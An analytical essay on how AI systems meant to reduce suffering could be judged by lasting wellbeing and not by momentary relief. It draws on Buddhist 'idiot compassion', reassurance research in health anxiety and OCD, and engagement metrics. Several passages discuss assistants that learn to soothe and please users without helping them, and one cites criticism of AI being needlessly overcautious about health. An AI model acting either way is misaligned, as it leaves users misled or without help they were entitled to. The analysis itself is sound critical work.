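# Measuring lasting wellbeing rather than momentary relief in AI meant to reduce suffering

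## AI that aims to reduce suffering, and the problem of idiot compassion

Some researchers and designers want to build AI systems whose central aim is to reduce suffering. Several of them draw on Buddhism, which has centered on suffering and its causes for roughly 2,500 years. The idea also matters in practice because many people already talk to chatbots about grief, loneliness, anxiety and trouble at home. Developers need to find out whether such a system works, and the easiest measures to collect are how long people use it, how they rate its replies, and whether they report feeling better when a conversation ends. A system can score well on all of these while the people using it are no better off a month later.

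Momentary relief here means a drop in distress during or just after a conversation, regardless of what happens later. Long-run wellbeing means how people feel, how they function and how they judge their own lives over weeks, months or years. Relief often contributes to wellbeing, since someone who calms down enough to sleep may handle the next day better. But relief can be measured within minutes, while changes in long-run wellbeing take weeks or longer to appear, so a designer who needs results within days can measure only relief.

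### Proposals that put care at the centre

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) offers the most general theory of this kind. It defines intelligence in terms of goals so that the definition can cover bacteria, dogs, people and machines. In this theory, an intelligent system can reach a goal with some competence even when circumstances change. The paper uses "stress" to mean the gap between the system's current state and the state it is working towards. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify and seek that relief.

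Stress in this sense requires no feeling, so even a bacterium short of sugar has it. A bacterium differs from a person in the size of the goals it can pursue, which Doctor and colleagues picture as a cone spreading out through space and time. The bacterium's cone covers only its immediate surroundings and the near future. A dog cares about more, though probably not about anything that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, and a person can care about events after their own death. An agent's concern extends to others when the sensors that normally monitor its own condition begin to register theirs as well. Wider concern brings harder problems to solve, so on this view care and intelligence grow together.

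The extreme case is the bodhisattva, the figure in Mahāyāna Buddhism who vows to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues propose this vow as a design principle, on the idea that an artificial agent should become more intelligent as it takes on the stress of more beings. A popular account on Buddhistdoor describes the model in terms of "SCI-loops" (stress, care, intelligence), which can split or merge and don't require a permanent self. The last point is important to Buddhists, who deny that such a self exists.

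Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) take up the idea in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* as a way of keeping very capable AI safe. They propose building four principles from contemplative practice into AI systems: mindfulness, emptiness (holding goals and beliefs as provisional), non-duality (not treating self and other as fundamentally separate) and boundless care (an unconditional concern for the flourishing of all beings). The first three are meant to make a system flexible and unselfish, and boundless care is meant to give it a reason to do good at all.

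They also sketch some mathematics for it, using active inference, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory an agent acts, and revises its beliefs, so as to keep its model of the world in agreement with what it observes. The quantity it tries to lower is free energy, which is roughly the size of the disagreement. For boundless care the formula is:

F = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / ( p(o | s, w, γ) p(s, w | u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

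In the fraction, q represents the system's beliefs about its own states (s), the wellbeing of others (w) and its possible courses of action (u), while p is its model of how these relate and produce its observations (o). The number γ sets how much weight the system gives to evidence about others' wellbeing, and Laukkonen and colleagues want that weight to be high for evidence of distress. Another being's suffering then counts as an error in the system's own model, and the system acts to remove the error.

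The system never observes a person's wellbeing (w) directly and has to infer it from its observations (o). If those observations consist of text typed into a chat window, calmer text can lower free energy (F) whether or not anything in the person's life has improved. An active inference agent can also lower F by revising its beliefs, without changing anything in the world. Laukkonen and colleagues see part of this danger. They want benevolent goals to operate over long as well as short spans of time, so that a system can recognise when some suffering is natural and serves a longer-term end, as in raising a child. They do not explain how the system would identify such suffering.

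Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, focus on health care, especially dementia care and palliative care. They argue that making AI compassionate would make the alleviation of suffering "explicit, rather than proxied". A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what one cares about, as the length of a hospital stay may stand in for health. They object that present systems pursue efficiency or some other proxy instead of aiming directly to relieve suffering.

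They offer a working definition of suffering as the distressing experience of losing, or being under threat of losing, some part of oneself, which extends the clinical idea of pain as tissue damage to a person's social and spiritual life. They point out that any calculation about suffering needs this sort of precision, and that health care already has rich indicators in health outcomes and physiological responses. But those indicators are also proxies. A slower pulse can mean that a patient has made peace with a diagnosis, or that a sedative has started to work. Even a system designed explicitly to relieve suffering has to rely on outward signs, because no instrument measures suffering directly. The choice of signs matters more once a system learns from them. Developers train assistants partly on which replies people approve of, and that training favours whatever raises approval.

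### How a gap can close

Doctor and colleagues note that stress is the inverse of satisfaction, and that the state an agent aims for depends on context and does not stay still. So the gap between how things are and how the agent would have them can shrink from either end. They give no formula for it, but a simple way to write the idea for a human being is

felt stress = a × |x − g|

where x is how things are, g is how the person wants them to be, and a is how much attention the gap is getting at the moment.

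Suppose a woman dreads Monday mornings because her manager belittles her in meetings. Her dread may lift because x changes, when the manager stops or she moves to another team. It may lift because g changes, and she no longer needs his good opinion. Or she may spend Sunday evening talking to a friendly chatbot, and a falls nearly to zero for an hour, then returns on Monday morning. If she rates her distress at 9 p.m. on Sunday, she can give the same number in all three cases.

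A change in g is the hardest of these to judge. Becoming less attached to what one wants is close to the core of Buddhist practice, and the woman who truly stops caring about her manager's opinion has gained something she will keep in her next job. But she might instead have concluded that she deserves no better. Philosophers call this adaptive preference. People who cannot get something come to want it less, and their contentment is then weak evidence that they are being treated well. Both kinds of change close the gap and may last for years. A later measurement would show that the chatbot's hour of distraction brought only brief relief, but it would not by itself distinguish freedom from resignation. That would require looking at what else changed, such as whether she now speaks up in meetings or has gone silent.

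"Reduce stress" is therefore an incomplete instruction. An engineer who adopts it also has to specify which of the three terms the system may change, and over what period. This doesn't refute the theory of Doctor and colleagues, who wanted a general account of minds rather than a score for chatbots.

### What the tests measured

Laukkonen and colleagues also ran tests, and the results look impressive. Understanding them requires knowing d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance of individual scores from their average). Researchers often use d to compare results across different scales. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

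Laukkonen and colleagues report effect sizes of d = 0.96 on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and d of more than 7 on the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the safety test, they took 100 AILuminate prompts that a model ought to handle with care, such as how to damage someone's reputation or cheat in an exam. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, once unchanged and six times with added instructions to reflect on one or more of the contemplative principles. GPT-4o also scored the replies. Replies to the unchanged prompts averaged 59.4 out of 100, and replies under the combined instructions averaged 74.7. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of about 16 gives the d of 0.96. Replies averaged 71.6 with boundless care alone and 64.7 with emptiness alone, the latter a gain too small to rule out chance.

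The test involved no real students, and its marking scheme scored the qualities of the replies rather than their effect on suffering. Harmfulness made up 20% of the score. Another 40% went to depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, and the marker was instructed to judge empathetic tone by looking for genuine care and the validation of legitimate concerns. Under the contemplative instructions, the model was meant to show much the same qualities, through compassion and honesty about uncertainty. So part of the gain may come from GPT-4o, as marker, recognising a manner that GPT-4o had been told to adopt in its replies. The result is still informative about safety, since a reply that steers someone away from cheating and towards a few hours of study is better than a bare refusal.

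In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives the best joint result, but each player does better individually by defecting, whatever the other does. Contemplative prompting raised both cooperation and the players' joint reward. A d above 7 is extremely rare in research on people, because it means that the two sets of scores hardly overlap. It is probably so large here because a model given the same instructions many times behaves nearly the same way each time, so the difference in means is divided by a tiny standard deviation. The rewards in the game are points, which don't affect anyone's distress.

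To learn whether a boundless-care assistant leaves people suffering less, researchers would need a randomised trial. They would recruit people in some distress and randomly assign them to the assistant or a comparison condition, such as an ordinary chatbot, a self-help leaflet or a waiting list. The groups should then differ at the start only by chance, so the assistant probably caused any clear difference some weeks later. Without a comparison condition, an improvement may only show that people tend to seek help at their worst and then recover somewhat anyway.

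Laukkonen and colleagues present their test as a pilot and call for better tests of the model, such as whether it revises its beliefs and prioritizes the flourishing of sentient beings. They also worry that companies will label products "compassionate" for branding, and suggest independent certification like that for organic food. A certifier would still need to know what happens to the people who use the product. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* criticizes benchmarks in general for covering what models can do and neglecting how they affect people. It cites research in which models that had passed conventional safety evaluations still worsened user outcomes in most of the high-risk scenarios tested. To address this, ImpactBench scores a model's conduct over a conversation of many turns. This comes closer to measuring the effects on users,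 but a conversation is only a short part of a user's life.

### Idiot compassion

Chögyam Trungpa, a Tibetan Buddhist teacher who settled in North America in 1970, called kindness that soothes without helping "idiot compassion". In his talks to Western students, he described it as wanting to do good to somebody but taking "good" to mean whatever is pleasant, and he attributed it partly to a lack of courage to say no.

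Pema Chödrön, an American nun and a student of Trungpa's, made the idea widely known. In *The Places That Scare You* (2001) she lists idiot compassion among the "near enemies" of compassion, states that people easily mistake for it. The term "near enemy" is at least as old as the *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual of practice, which gives ordinary grief as compassion's near enemy and cruelty as its far enemy. Chödrön describes idiot compassion as the habit of being nice to avoid conflict or protect one's good image when the situation calls for a firm no. Someone in an aggressive relationship does not help the other person by putting up with the aggression, and may need to set a limit for both their sakes. Elsewhere she compares idiot compassion to enabling, the word that families of alcoholics use for help that keeps the drinking going. The helper cannot bear to watch the other person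 suffer, so they give that person what they want and feel better themselves.

The charge, then, is that the kindness fails to do the other person good and that it serves the helper's comfort. Trungpa and Chödrön were writing about people, and only the first part applies easily to a chatbot, which, as far as anyone knows, has no discomfort of its own to escape. Even so, an assistant may learn to avoid saying no if training rewards replies that users like. Its maker may also gain when users leave content, in which case the self-interest is the maker's. Skill at reading emotion does not protect against this. Graves and Compson report an argument by Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather that a machine whose empathy goes no further than detecting feelings would be well placed to manipulate them.

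The traditional remedy is to pair compassion (karuṇā) with wisdom (prajñā), which here means insight into how suffering arises. Laukkonen and colleagues repeat an old comparison of the two to the wings of a bird. Someone with insight but no compassion has "cold wisdom" and leaves others to their troubles. Someone with compassion but no insight has "dumb compassion" and may exhaust themselves helping, misunderstand the causes of the distress, or grow attached to being the helper. Dumb compassion is very close to Trungpa's idea, but although the paper is about AI design, it offers no test for telling a wise system from a dumbly compassionate one. *Compassion at the Frontier*, an account of a Mind & Life dialogue (part of a long-running series of meetings on contemplation and science), raises a more basic doubt about whether compassion can be taken out of its context and installed in a machine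 as a value.

People who refuse comfort, or are merely harsh, can also misuse the concept of idiot compassion by claiming to act for the other person's long-term good. A charge of idiot compassion therefore needs evidence, just as a claim of helping does. Because the charge is about consequences, checking it requires following the person for a while.

### Three kinds of duḥkha

Wisdom about how suffering arises depends on what one takes suffering to be. Translators usually render the Sanskrit word duḥkha (dukkha in Pali) as "suffering," but the word is broader and includes a dissatisfaction that persists when nothing hurts. Early Buddhist discourses divide it into three kinds, which later commentaries explain at length.

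Duḥkha as pain is ordinary suffering, such as toothache, grief, panic or humiliation. Everyone recognises it, and it is what people normally want help with.

Duḥkha as change concerns pleasant things. A good evening ends or a compliment wears off, and the more one depended on it, the more its loss hurts. The commentaries count the pleasant feeling itself as this kind of duḥkha, because it will bring distress when it ends.

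Duḥkha as conditioned existence is the least obvious kind. Everything in a life, including the self, depends on changing causes and conditions, so nothing in it can provide the lasting security that people look for. In the Buddhist analysis, this leaves a background strain even in comfortable lives, and the strain lasts as long as the craving and misunderstanding beneath it.

A soothing conversation mainly relieves pain. The woman with the bullying manager feels less dread on Sunday night, which is a real benefit. But her calm is a pleasant state that will end, so it falls under duḥkha as change, and if she comes to depend on it, she has one more thing to lose. The deeper strain lies in her need for approval and security, which may not have changed.

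Buddhism also values pain relief. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, an eighth-century guide to the bodhisattva's path and a source for Laukkonen and colleagues, the monk Śāntideva wishes to be doctor, medicine and nurse to the sick until they are well, a wish that includes relieving pain but extends beyond the next hour. A designer can use the threefold division without accepting Buddhist claims about the self or rebirth. A measure of pain during a conversation covers one part of what this tradition means by suffering, and a system could improve that part while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

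### Three kinds of wellbeing

Psychologists and economists have divided wellbeing into kinds in a similar way, and most studies of AI and wellbeing measure one or more of those below.

Hedonic wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. The idea goes back to ancient hedonists and to Jeremy Bentham, who hoped to add up pleasures and subtract pains. Researchers measure it by asking people how cheerful, calm, sad or anxious they feel now or have felt over the past day or week. Momentary relief is a very brief improvement in hedonic wellbeing, but researchers can also measure hedonic wellbeing over the long run, for example by messaging the same people at random times for a year.

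Evaluative wellbeing is a person's overall judgement of their life. Researchers often measure it by asking people to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to name the step they stand on. This judgement can differ from how a person feels day to day. A junior doctor on night shifts may be tired and irritable most of the week and still place herself on the eighth step, because she is doing what she set out to do. Evaluations have the weakness that appeared with the change in g, which is that they depend on the standard a person applies. Someone who has learned to expect little may give a high answer.

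Eudaimonic wellbeing is functioning well. The name comes from Aristotle's eudaimonia, which is a life of excellent activity rather than a state of mind. Psychologists usually break it down into purpose, growth, autonomy, competence and good relationships, and have questionnaires to measure these. Since it concerns what a person is doing and becoming, eudaimonic wellbeing can rise during a hard period, such as the months after someone stops drinking, and fall during a comfortable one. The difference between functioning well and feeling good matters in a case that Graves and Compson discuss, from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In it, elderly patients choose robots to look after them and feel happier than they would with human carers. Sparrow holds that they are still worse off, because they have lost relationships within a community and respect as persons, and he calls purely robotic care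 of the old dystopian. Graves and Compson agree about purely robotic care, but they expect some robotic care to come regardless and want it to be as compassionate as possible. Sparrow's patients would score higher on a hedonic measure with robots than with human carers, and they might also rate their lives as better overall.

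## When relief helps and when it prolongs suffering

Suppose a person rates their distress from 0 to 100 just before a conversation and again when it ends. Momentary relief is the first rating minus the second. A drop from 70 to 45 is 25 points of relief, and the number is negative if the person ends up more distressed.

A conversation helps someone if their life over the following weeks or months goes better than it would have without it. Measuring relief means comparing how a person feels now with how they felt an hour earlier. Measuring help means comparing how their life goes with how it would otherwise have gone, which nobody can observe directly. Relief and help can each occur without the other. A chat about football may calm a man who is waiting for a scan but change nothing else. A man whose friend tells him to see someone about his drinking may be upset for the evening but live years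 longer as a result.

### Three people who talk to a chatbot

The first of three invented examples is a man with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness that normal test results don't settle for long. Every night he describes a symptom to a chatbot and asks whether it is cancer. The chatbot reasonably tells him that it very probably isn't, and he goes to bed, but the next night he asks again.

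A woman whose husband died this week can't sleep, and at three in the morning she wants company and kind words rather than help solving a problem.

The third is the woman whose manager belittles her in meetings. She now talks to the chatbot every evening, and it listens, agrees that his behaviour sounds hurtful and helps her wind down. She had been thinking of asking for a transfer, but by bedtime the job always seems bearable, and a year later she is still in it.

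All three would report relief, but the man is probably getting worse, while the widow is probably getting what she needs. The bullied employee's case is harder to judge because it depends on what she would have done without the comfort. If it kept her from moving to a better team by spring, it harmed her considerably, but if she had no other way to pay the rent, it may have been the best help available.

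### How relief can keep a fear going

The man's case is the best understood. One night he notices a sore spot on his tongue and his distress jumps from 30 to 70. He asks the chatbot, and within minutes his distress falls to 35. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where an action becomes more likely because it removed something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal, and the process is often harmless, as when someone learns to take aspirin for a headache. The next time the man finds a sore spot, he will feel the urge to ask sooner.

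Asking also leaves the fear untested. He believes something like "if I don't check, I'll miss it and die", and perhaps also "I can't bear not knowing". Because he always asks, he never finds out what happens when he doesn't, and if he stays well, he can credit his vigilance. Clinicians call such acts safety behaviours. *An experimental investigation of the role of safety-seeking behaviours* (Salkovskis, Clark and colleagues, 1999) tested the hypothesis, in people with panic disorder, that these behaviours maintain anxiety by keeping patients from benefiting from experiences that would contradict their fears.

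Then the doubt comes back. The chatbot relied on his description of the sore spot, and perhaps he forgot to mention that it bled. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that many people ask for more reassurance because they doubt the quality or sincerity of what they have just received. *Illness anxiety disorder* describes earlier interviews in which people with hypochondriasis (an older name for severe health anxiety) said they wanted certainty and might consult another doctor if a symptom persisted. Nobody can give them complete certainty about their bodies, so they can keep asking indefinitely.

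People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts, such as that they left the gas on or are secretly wicked, and do something to reduce the distress, often asking someone for reassurance. In interviews for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, people with OCD and people with health anxiety both described reassurance as hard to resist and time-consuming, and some used it to pass responsibility to another person. The interviewers distinguished this from seeking support, which far fewer people in the health anxiety group did. Someone seeking reassurance wants an answer that removes a threat, whereas a widow seeking support already knows the worst and wants someone with her while she bears it.

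### What happens after a doctor says "nothing serious"

Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, followed 60 patients after a physician had examined their stomachs with a camera and told them that nothing was seriously wrong. Patients' worry about their health fell markedly immediately afterwards. Among those with high health anxiety, worry had risen again by the next day and was still up a year later. Patients with medium health anxiety mostly kept the benefit for the whole year, and those with low health anxiety had little worry throughout.

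Health anxiety researchers quoted in AusDoc's *5 ways to help patients with health anxiety* compare reassurance for these patients to "an addictive drug" that wears off quickly. The gastroscopy results support the claim that reassurance wears off, but they can't show that it made anyone worse, because every patient received it.

Olatunji, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of safety behaviors on health anxiety*, come closer to showing harm. They randomly assigned 60 people to two groups. One group performed a range of health-related safety behaviours every day for a week, while the other only recorded what they normally did. Health anxiety, fear of contamination and avoidance all rose more in the first group, perhaps because its members spent the week thinking about their health. General anxiety did not differ between the groups, so measuring only general anxiety would have missed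 the harm. Because the first group performed many different behaviours, the experiment can't show how much asking for reassurance contributes by itself.

The man's question is a sensible one for people who have had cancer. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) studied recorded consultations with 95 patients in remission from breast or testicular cancer. Doctors offered some form of reassurance in 97% of consultations. Patients' anxiety fell after the first appointment but returned to its starting level before the next one. The size of the initial fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance. But among the patients who were most anxious to begin with, those who heard more unprompted remarks such as "you look well" became more anxious by the next appointment. The last questionnaire came just before another check-up, when most people would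 be nervous. This may explain part of the return to the starting level, but not why more reassurance went with a worse outcome in the most anxious patients. However, the doctors weren't following a script, and may have noticed something in those patients that the questionnaires didn't measure.

Reassurance can last when it comes with an explanation. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* reviews a study by Petrie and colleagues of patients having tests for chest pain. Before the test, some patients discussed what a normal result would mean, some received a pamphlet, and a control group had neither. Afterwards, the discussion group averaged 42.0 on a reassurance scale, the pamphlet group 39.2 and the control group 35.8, and the difference was still there a month later. *Reconceptualizing negative endoscopy as a positive contextual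 indicator* makes a compatible point about normal endoscopies, after which relief often fades within weeks if the symptoms continue and nobody has explained them. A patient can use an explanation again when the pain returns, whereas "it isn't cancer" applies only to the symptom he asked about.

### Treatment that feels worse first

The standard psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, withholds relief on purpose. The patient faces what they fear and refrains from the act that usually calms them. The man might read an article about mouth cancer and go to bed without asking anything. His distress would rise and stay high for a while.

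Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why exposure is supposed to work. According to the current theory, it builds a second link that competes with the old one between a sore spot and death, rather than erasing it. The new link comes from the difference between what the patient expected, a night of unbearable panic, and what happened, a bad hour followed by sleep. Reassurance ends the uncertainty before he can make that comparison.

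*An experimental analysis of hypochondriasis* reports an experiment in which researchers exposed 27 patients to something that triggered their own health fears, then let 14 of them check or seek reassurance and told the other 13 not to. Anxiety fell in both groups over the next hour, but more gradually in the second. A rating taken early in the hour would therefore have favoured checking. It would be more useful for the man to know that the fear subsides without any checking, which his evening routine keeps him from learning.

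Comfort does not always spoil treatment. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) reviewed the research on safety behaviours during exposure and called the findings limited, mixed and controversial. Milosevic (2011), in *The Roles of Safety Behaviour in the Cognitive-Behavioural Treatment of Anxiety Disorders*, notes evidence that allowing some safety behaviours may improve results, or at least make people more willing to accept the treatment. Distress does no good by itself either, because exposure is meant to teach something specific, and a chatbot that merely upset the man would teach him nothing.

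### Reassurance that never runs out

Other people usually limit the cycle. A wife who has answered the same question four times gets tired of it, and a sister says "we've been through this". Zaboski and colleagues point out that a chatbot replies within seconds, addresses the exact fear, and keeps answering as the person rephrases the question until the reply feels right. It may also go along with the person's own view of the danger. They compare the chatbot to a relative drawn into a patient's rituals, which often makes symptoms worse, except that a therapist can ask a relative to stop.

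This theory has good clinical parallels, but Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this kind of learning. Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, an opinion article without new data. They expect harm mainly when people use such systems very often and the design doesn't prompt them to reflect.

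The evidence so far is mostly testimony. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, and 31 of them described compulsions that involved AI. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed to them or had them make decisions, and many wanted advice on how to stop. One said their friends probably thought they were better, when they had only moved their questions to ChatGPT. So even people close to a user can misjudge how the user is doing. But another poster said reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral, and a third reported that ChatGPT had begun refusing to give it. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and didn't sample them at random, so they can't show how common any of this is.

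*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) draws on a much longer record of one person. The first author, who has panic disorder, analysed three years of his own conversations with ChatGPT. In one episode he sent a blood pressure reading and asked whether it was safe or dangerous. ChatGPT told him that one reading didn't establish an emergency. He kept measuring until he could report that it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT then asked him to stop checking, and he admitted to more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The published exchange ends with ChatGPT's advice to stop, so it doesn't show whether he did.

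The rest of his record is less bleak. Of 792 replies about panic, he classed 114 as mainly reassurance and 97 as mainly attempts to interrupt his checking, so the system did more than soothe him. Familiar explanations made some sensations less frightening, and full panic attacks became much rarer over the three years. He was also taking medication for much of that time and seeing a counsellor every month, so nobody can tell whether the system, the medication or the counselling caused the improvement.

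Simply refusing to reassure someone can also be dangerous. *Reassuringly Calm?* (2015) concludes that reassurance is the only fix people with untreated OCD have, and that advising them to stop seeking it is potentially harmful. Vague caution is no better. *Position* (2025) criticises AI systems for being too careful about health. In one of its examples, a user was worried about complications from a procedure, and Google's AI Overview and Perplexity both gave answers that could needlessly increase the worry. The man may also one night have a symptom that a doctor should see.

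Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how a person knows when to stop. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an exposure exercise stops when the plan is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when it feels right. This rule fits the man very well, but it would also count against the widow, who stops when she feels able to sleep. It therefore shouldn't be applied far beyond the disorders it was written for.

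### Avoidance, and going over it again

The bullied employee has a different problem, because her distress is a response to real humiliation by her manager. She may need to act on her question, whereas the man needs to learn that he can leave his unanswered.

Avoidance rewards her the same way asking rewards him. Each time she puts off the conversation about a transfer, her dread lifts, and putting it off again becomes easier. The evening chats also take away some of the discomfort that might have pushed her to act. Continuing to soothe her every night without ever raising the transfer could be idiot compassion.

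The content of the talk also matters. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for friends who repeatedly go over the same problems, speculating about causes and dwelling on how bad they feel. When she and her colleagues followed schoolchildren over several months, girls who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends but also more depressed and anxious, while boys who did so became closer without the rise in symptoms. Such talk feels supportive because it can bring friends closer. A chatbot that asks the employee every day to say more about what he did that day may produce the same kind of talk without the friendship.

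Some users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, practised difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them, for example with a supervisor at work, according to interviews for the research in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. An employee who spent twenty minutes rehearsing a request for a transfer might close the app more nervous than when she opened it.

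### Twenty-eight days on a 0 to 100 scale

Relief and help can have opposite effects on distress, as in this example with invented numbers. Two people each start with a baseline distress of 60 and have one conversation a day. The first is soothed, which lowers distress by 20 points for two hours but raises the baseline by 0.5 points a day. The second is helped, which raises distress by 5 points for two hours but lowers the baseline by 1 point a day.

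Two hours is a twelfth of a day, so soothing takes 20 × 2/24, or about 1.7 points, off that day's average, and help adds about 0.4. If the baseline moves overnight, the figures are:

| Day | Soothing: before → after | Soothing: day's average | Help: before → after | Help: day's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 → 40 | 58.3 | 60 → 65 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 61 → 41 | 59.3 | 58 → 63 | 58.4 |
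| 4 | 61.5 → 41.5 | 59.8 | 57 → 62 | 57.4 |
| 18 | 68.5 → 48.5 | 66.8 | 43 → 48 | 43.4 |
| 28 | 73.5 → 53.5 | 71.8 | 33 → 38 | 33.4 |

The soothed person is better off for the first two days, but the helped person is better off from day 3 onward. From day 4, the helped person has also had less total distress since the start. After day 28, baseline distress is 74 for the soothed person and 32 for the helped person. Yet soothing scores better on every before-and-after rating, because it lowers distress by 20 points each time while helping raises it by 5. The ratings wrongly favour soothing even from day 18 onward, when the helped person at their worst is less distressed than the soothed person at their best.

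Other numbers reverse the result. The helped person's daily average pulls ahead once the number of days since the first exceeds

(S + H) × h / 24 ÷ (s + r)

where S is the drop from soothing, H the rise from help, h the hours each lasts, s the daily rise in baseline under soothing and r the daily fall under help. Here that comes to 1.4 days. If soothing did nothing to the baseline and help lowered it by only 0.05 points a day, soothing would give the better day for six weeks. And if a calm evening meant better sleep, so that soothing lowered the baseline faster than help did, soothing would win from the first day by every measure. The example proves that before-and-after ratings can be wrong every time. How often they are wrong in real life depends on the values of s and r for real people, which arithmetic can't supply.

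### The case for relief

An hour without dread is good for the person who has it, even if it brings no later benefit. Two calm hours every evening add up to 730 in a year. Anyone who would withhold those hours for the sake of a later benefit accepts a definite loss for an uncertain gain, and the loss usually falls on someone else.

Often relief is also all that anyone can give. A nurse gives morphine to a dying patient who is struggling to breathe, sits with her, and does the same again a few hours later. The relief wears off each time, but nobody thinks the care has failed. Even with the numbers above, which heavily favour help, soothing produces less total distress over the first three days, so it is the better choice for a person with three days left.

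The widow has longer to live, but her distress in the first week doesn't need fixing. It is a normal response to losing her husband, and for most people such grief eases over months without treatment. Pressing her to work through it now might do harm. Psychologists used to offer people single-session debriefings soon after a disaster to go over what had happened, but the World Health Organization now advises against the practice. Bereavement isn't the same as trauma, but this history is a reason not to assume that a harder conversation is more helpful.

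Relief can also make harder work possible. An employee whose distress is at 85 at eleven at night will not write a good letter to the head of personnel, but she might after a calm evening and some sleep. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) borrows two terms for this from attachment theory. A safe haven is someone to run to when distressed, and a secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go out and do things. De Freitas finds good evidence that AI companions can be safe havens, including an experiment in which they eased loneliness after each session for a week, though the benefit didn't build up from one session to the next. He calls the evidence that they work as secure bases the most tentative part of his case.

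These arguments are strongest for the dying patient and the widow, and they reasonably justify the employee's chatbot for a few weeks. They are weakest for the man, because relief itself feeds his fear. But on the first night a chatbot may have no way to tell him from someone who has found a lump, needs one sensible answer and will never ask again, and the difference appears when he comes back.

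## Engagement: why coming back is weak evidence of being helped

A man with health anxiety returns to his chatbot every night because the reassurance from each answer fades. In the company's usage data, his visits look the same as a satisfied customer's.

Engagement means how much people use a system. Developers usually track time spent, messages sent, return visits (how many days a week or month someone opens the app) and retention (the share of new users still active after a set period). If 1,000 people install an app for loneliness on 1 June and 300 open it on 1 July, its 30-day retention is 30%. Software records all this for every user at almost no cost, whereas only some people answer questionnaires. Engagement also tends to bring in money from subscriptions and advertising, so companies have a reason to track it whether or not it is related to wellbeing.

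### The argument from return

The argument for treating engagement as a measure of benefit is that people go back to what benefits them and give up what doesn't, so if users keep going back to a chatbot, it benefits them. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people value from what they choose. There are good reasons to take it seriously. Adults usually know their own lives better than a designer does, and giving up half an hour every evening is a bigger commitment than ticking "very satisfied".

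The usage data show that people go back, so the argument depends on the claim that they go back to what benefits them. But a return shows only that someone wanted to open the app at that moment. Inferring benefit from it requires assuming that people want what they enjoy and that what they enjoy does them good. The man with health anxiety is a counterexample to the second assumption, since the relief he gets feeds his fear. The first can also fail, because people can want things without enjoying them much.

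This can happen within a single session, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows with a mathematical model of online platforms. The user in the model has an impulsive side, which reacts to one item at a time, and a deliberate side, which compares the session with other uses of the time. At some point the deliberate side has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive side. If p is the chance that an item is tempting, the user stays on after wanting to stop for an average of

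p / (1 − p)

further items. The paper calls a high p "moreishness", the quality that makes it hard to put down a bag of crisps. If p is zero, people leave as soon as they have had enough, and a longer session does mean more benefit.

Some invented numbers show what happens otherwise. Suppose each useful message is worth one point more than whatever else the person might be doing, and each message after they wanted to stop is worth one point less. One person gets 11 useful messages and has a p of 0.5, so she stays for an average of one more. Another gets three useful messages and has a p of 0.9, so he stays for an average of nine more. Both sessions average 12 messages, but she gains ten points and he loses six.

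### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure that something gives, from wanting, the pull towards it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that the two depend on partly different brain processes. In the 1980s most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Experimenters then destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains that respond to rewards. The rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without showing any more pleasure in it.

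An experiment with cocaine users shows something similar in people. On one day they could press one button for an injection of salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more, so a usage log would have shown a clear preference.

Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems more reactive to reminders of the drug, so they come to want it more, while their liking for it may fall or stay the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, but their liking for it stayed high and stable. Someone can therefore be in trouble with a product they still enjoy, and asking whether they enjoy it won't reveal the problem.

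This theory was developed to explain drug addiction. Robinson and Berridge now extend it to gambling, binge eating and similar behaviour, but only in some especially vulnerable people. Even with heroin, most people who try it don't become addicted. The drug research shows that people can keep using something without enjoying it, but not how often this happens with chatbots.

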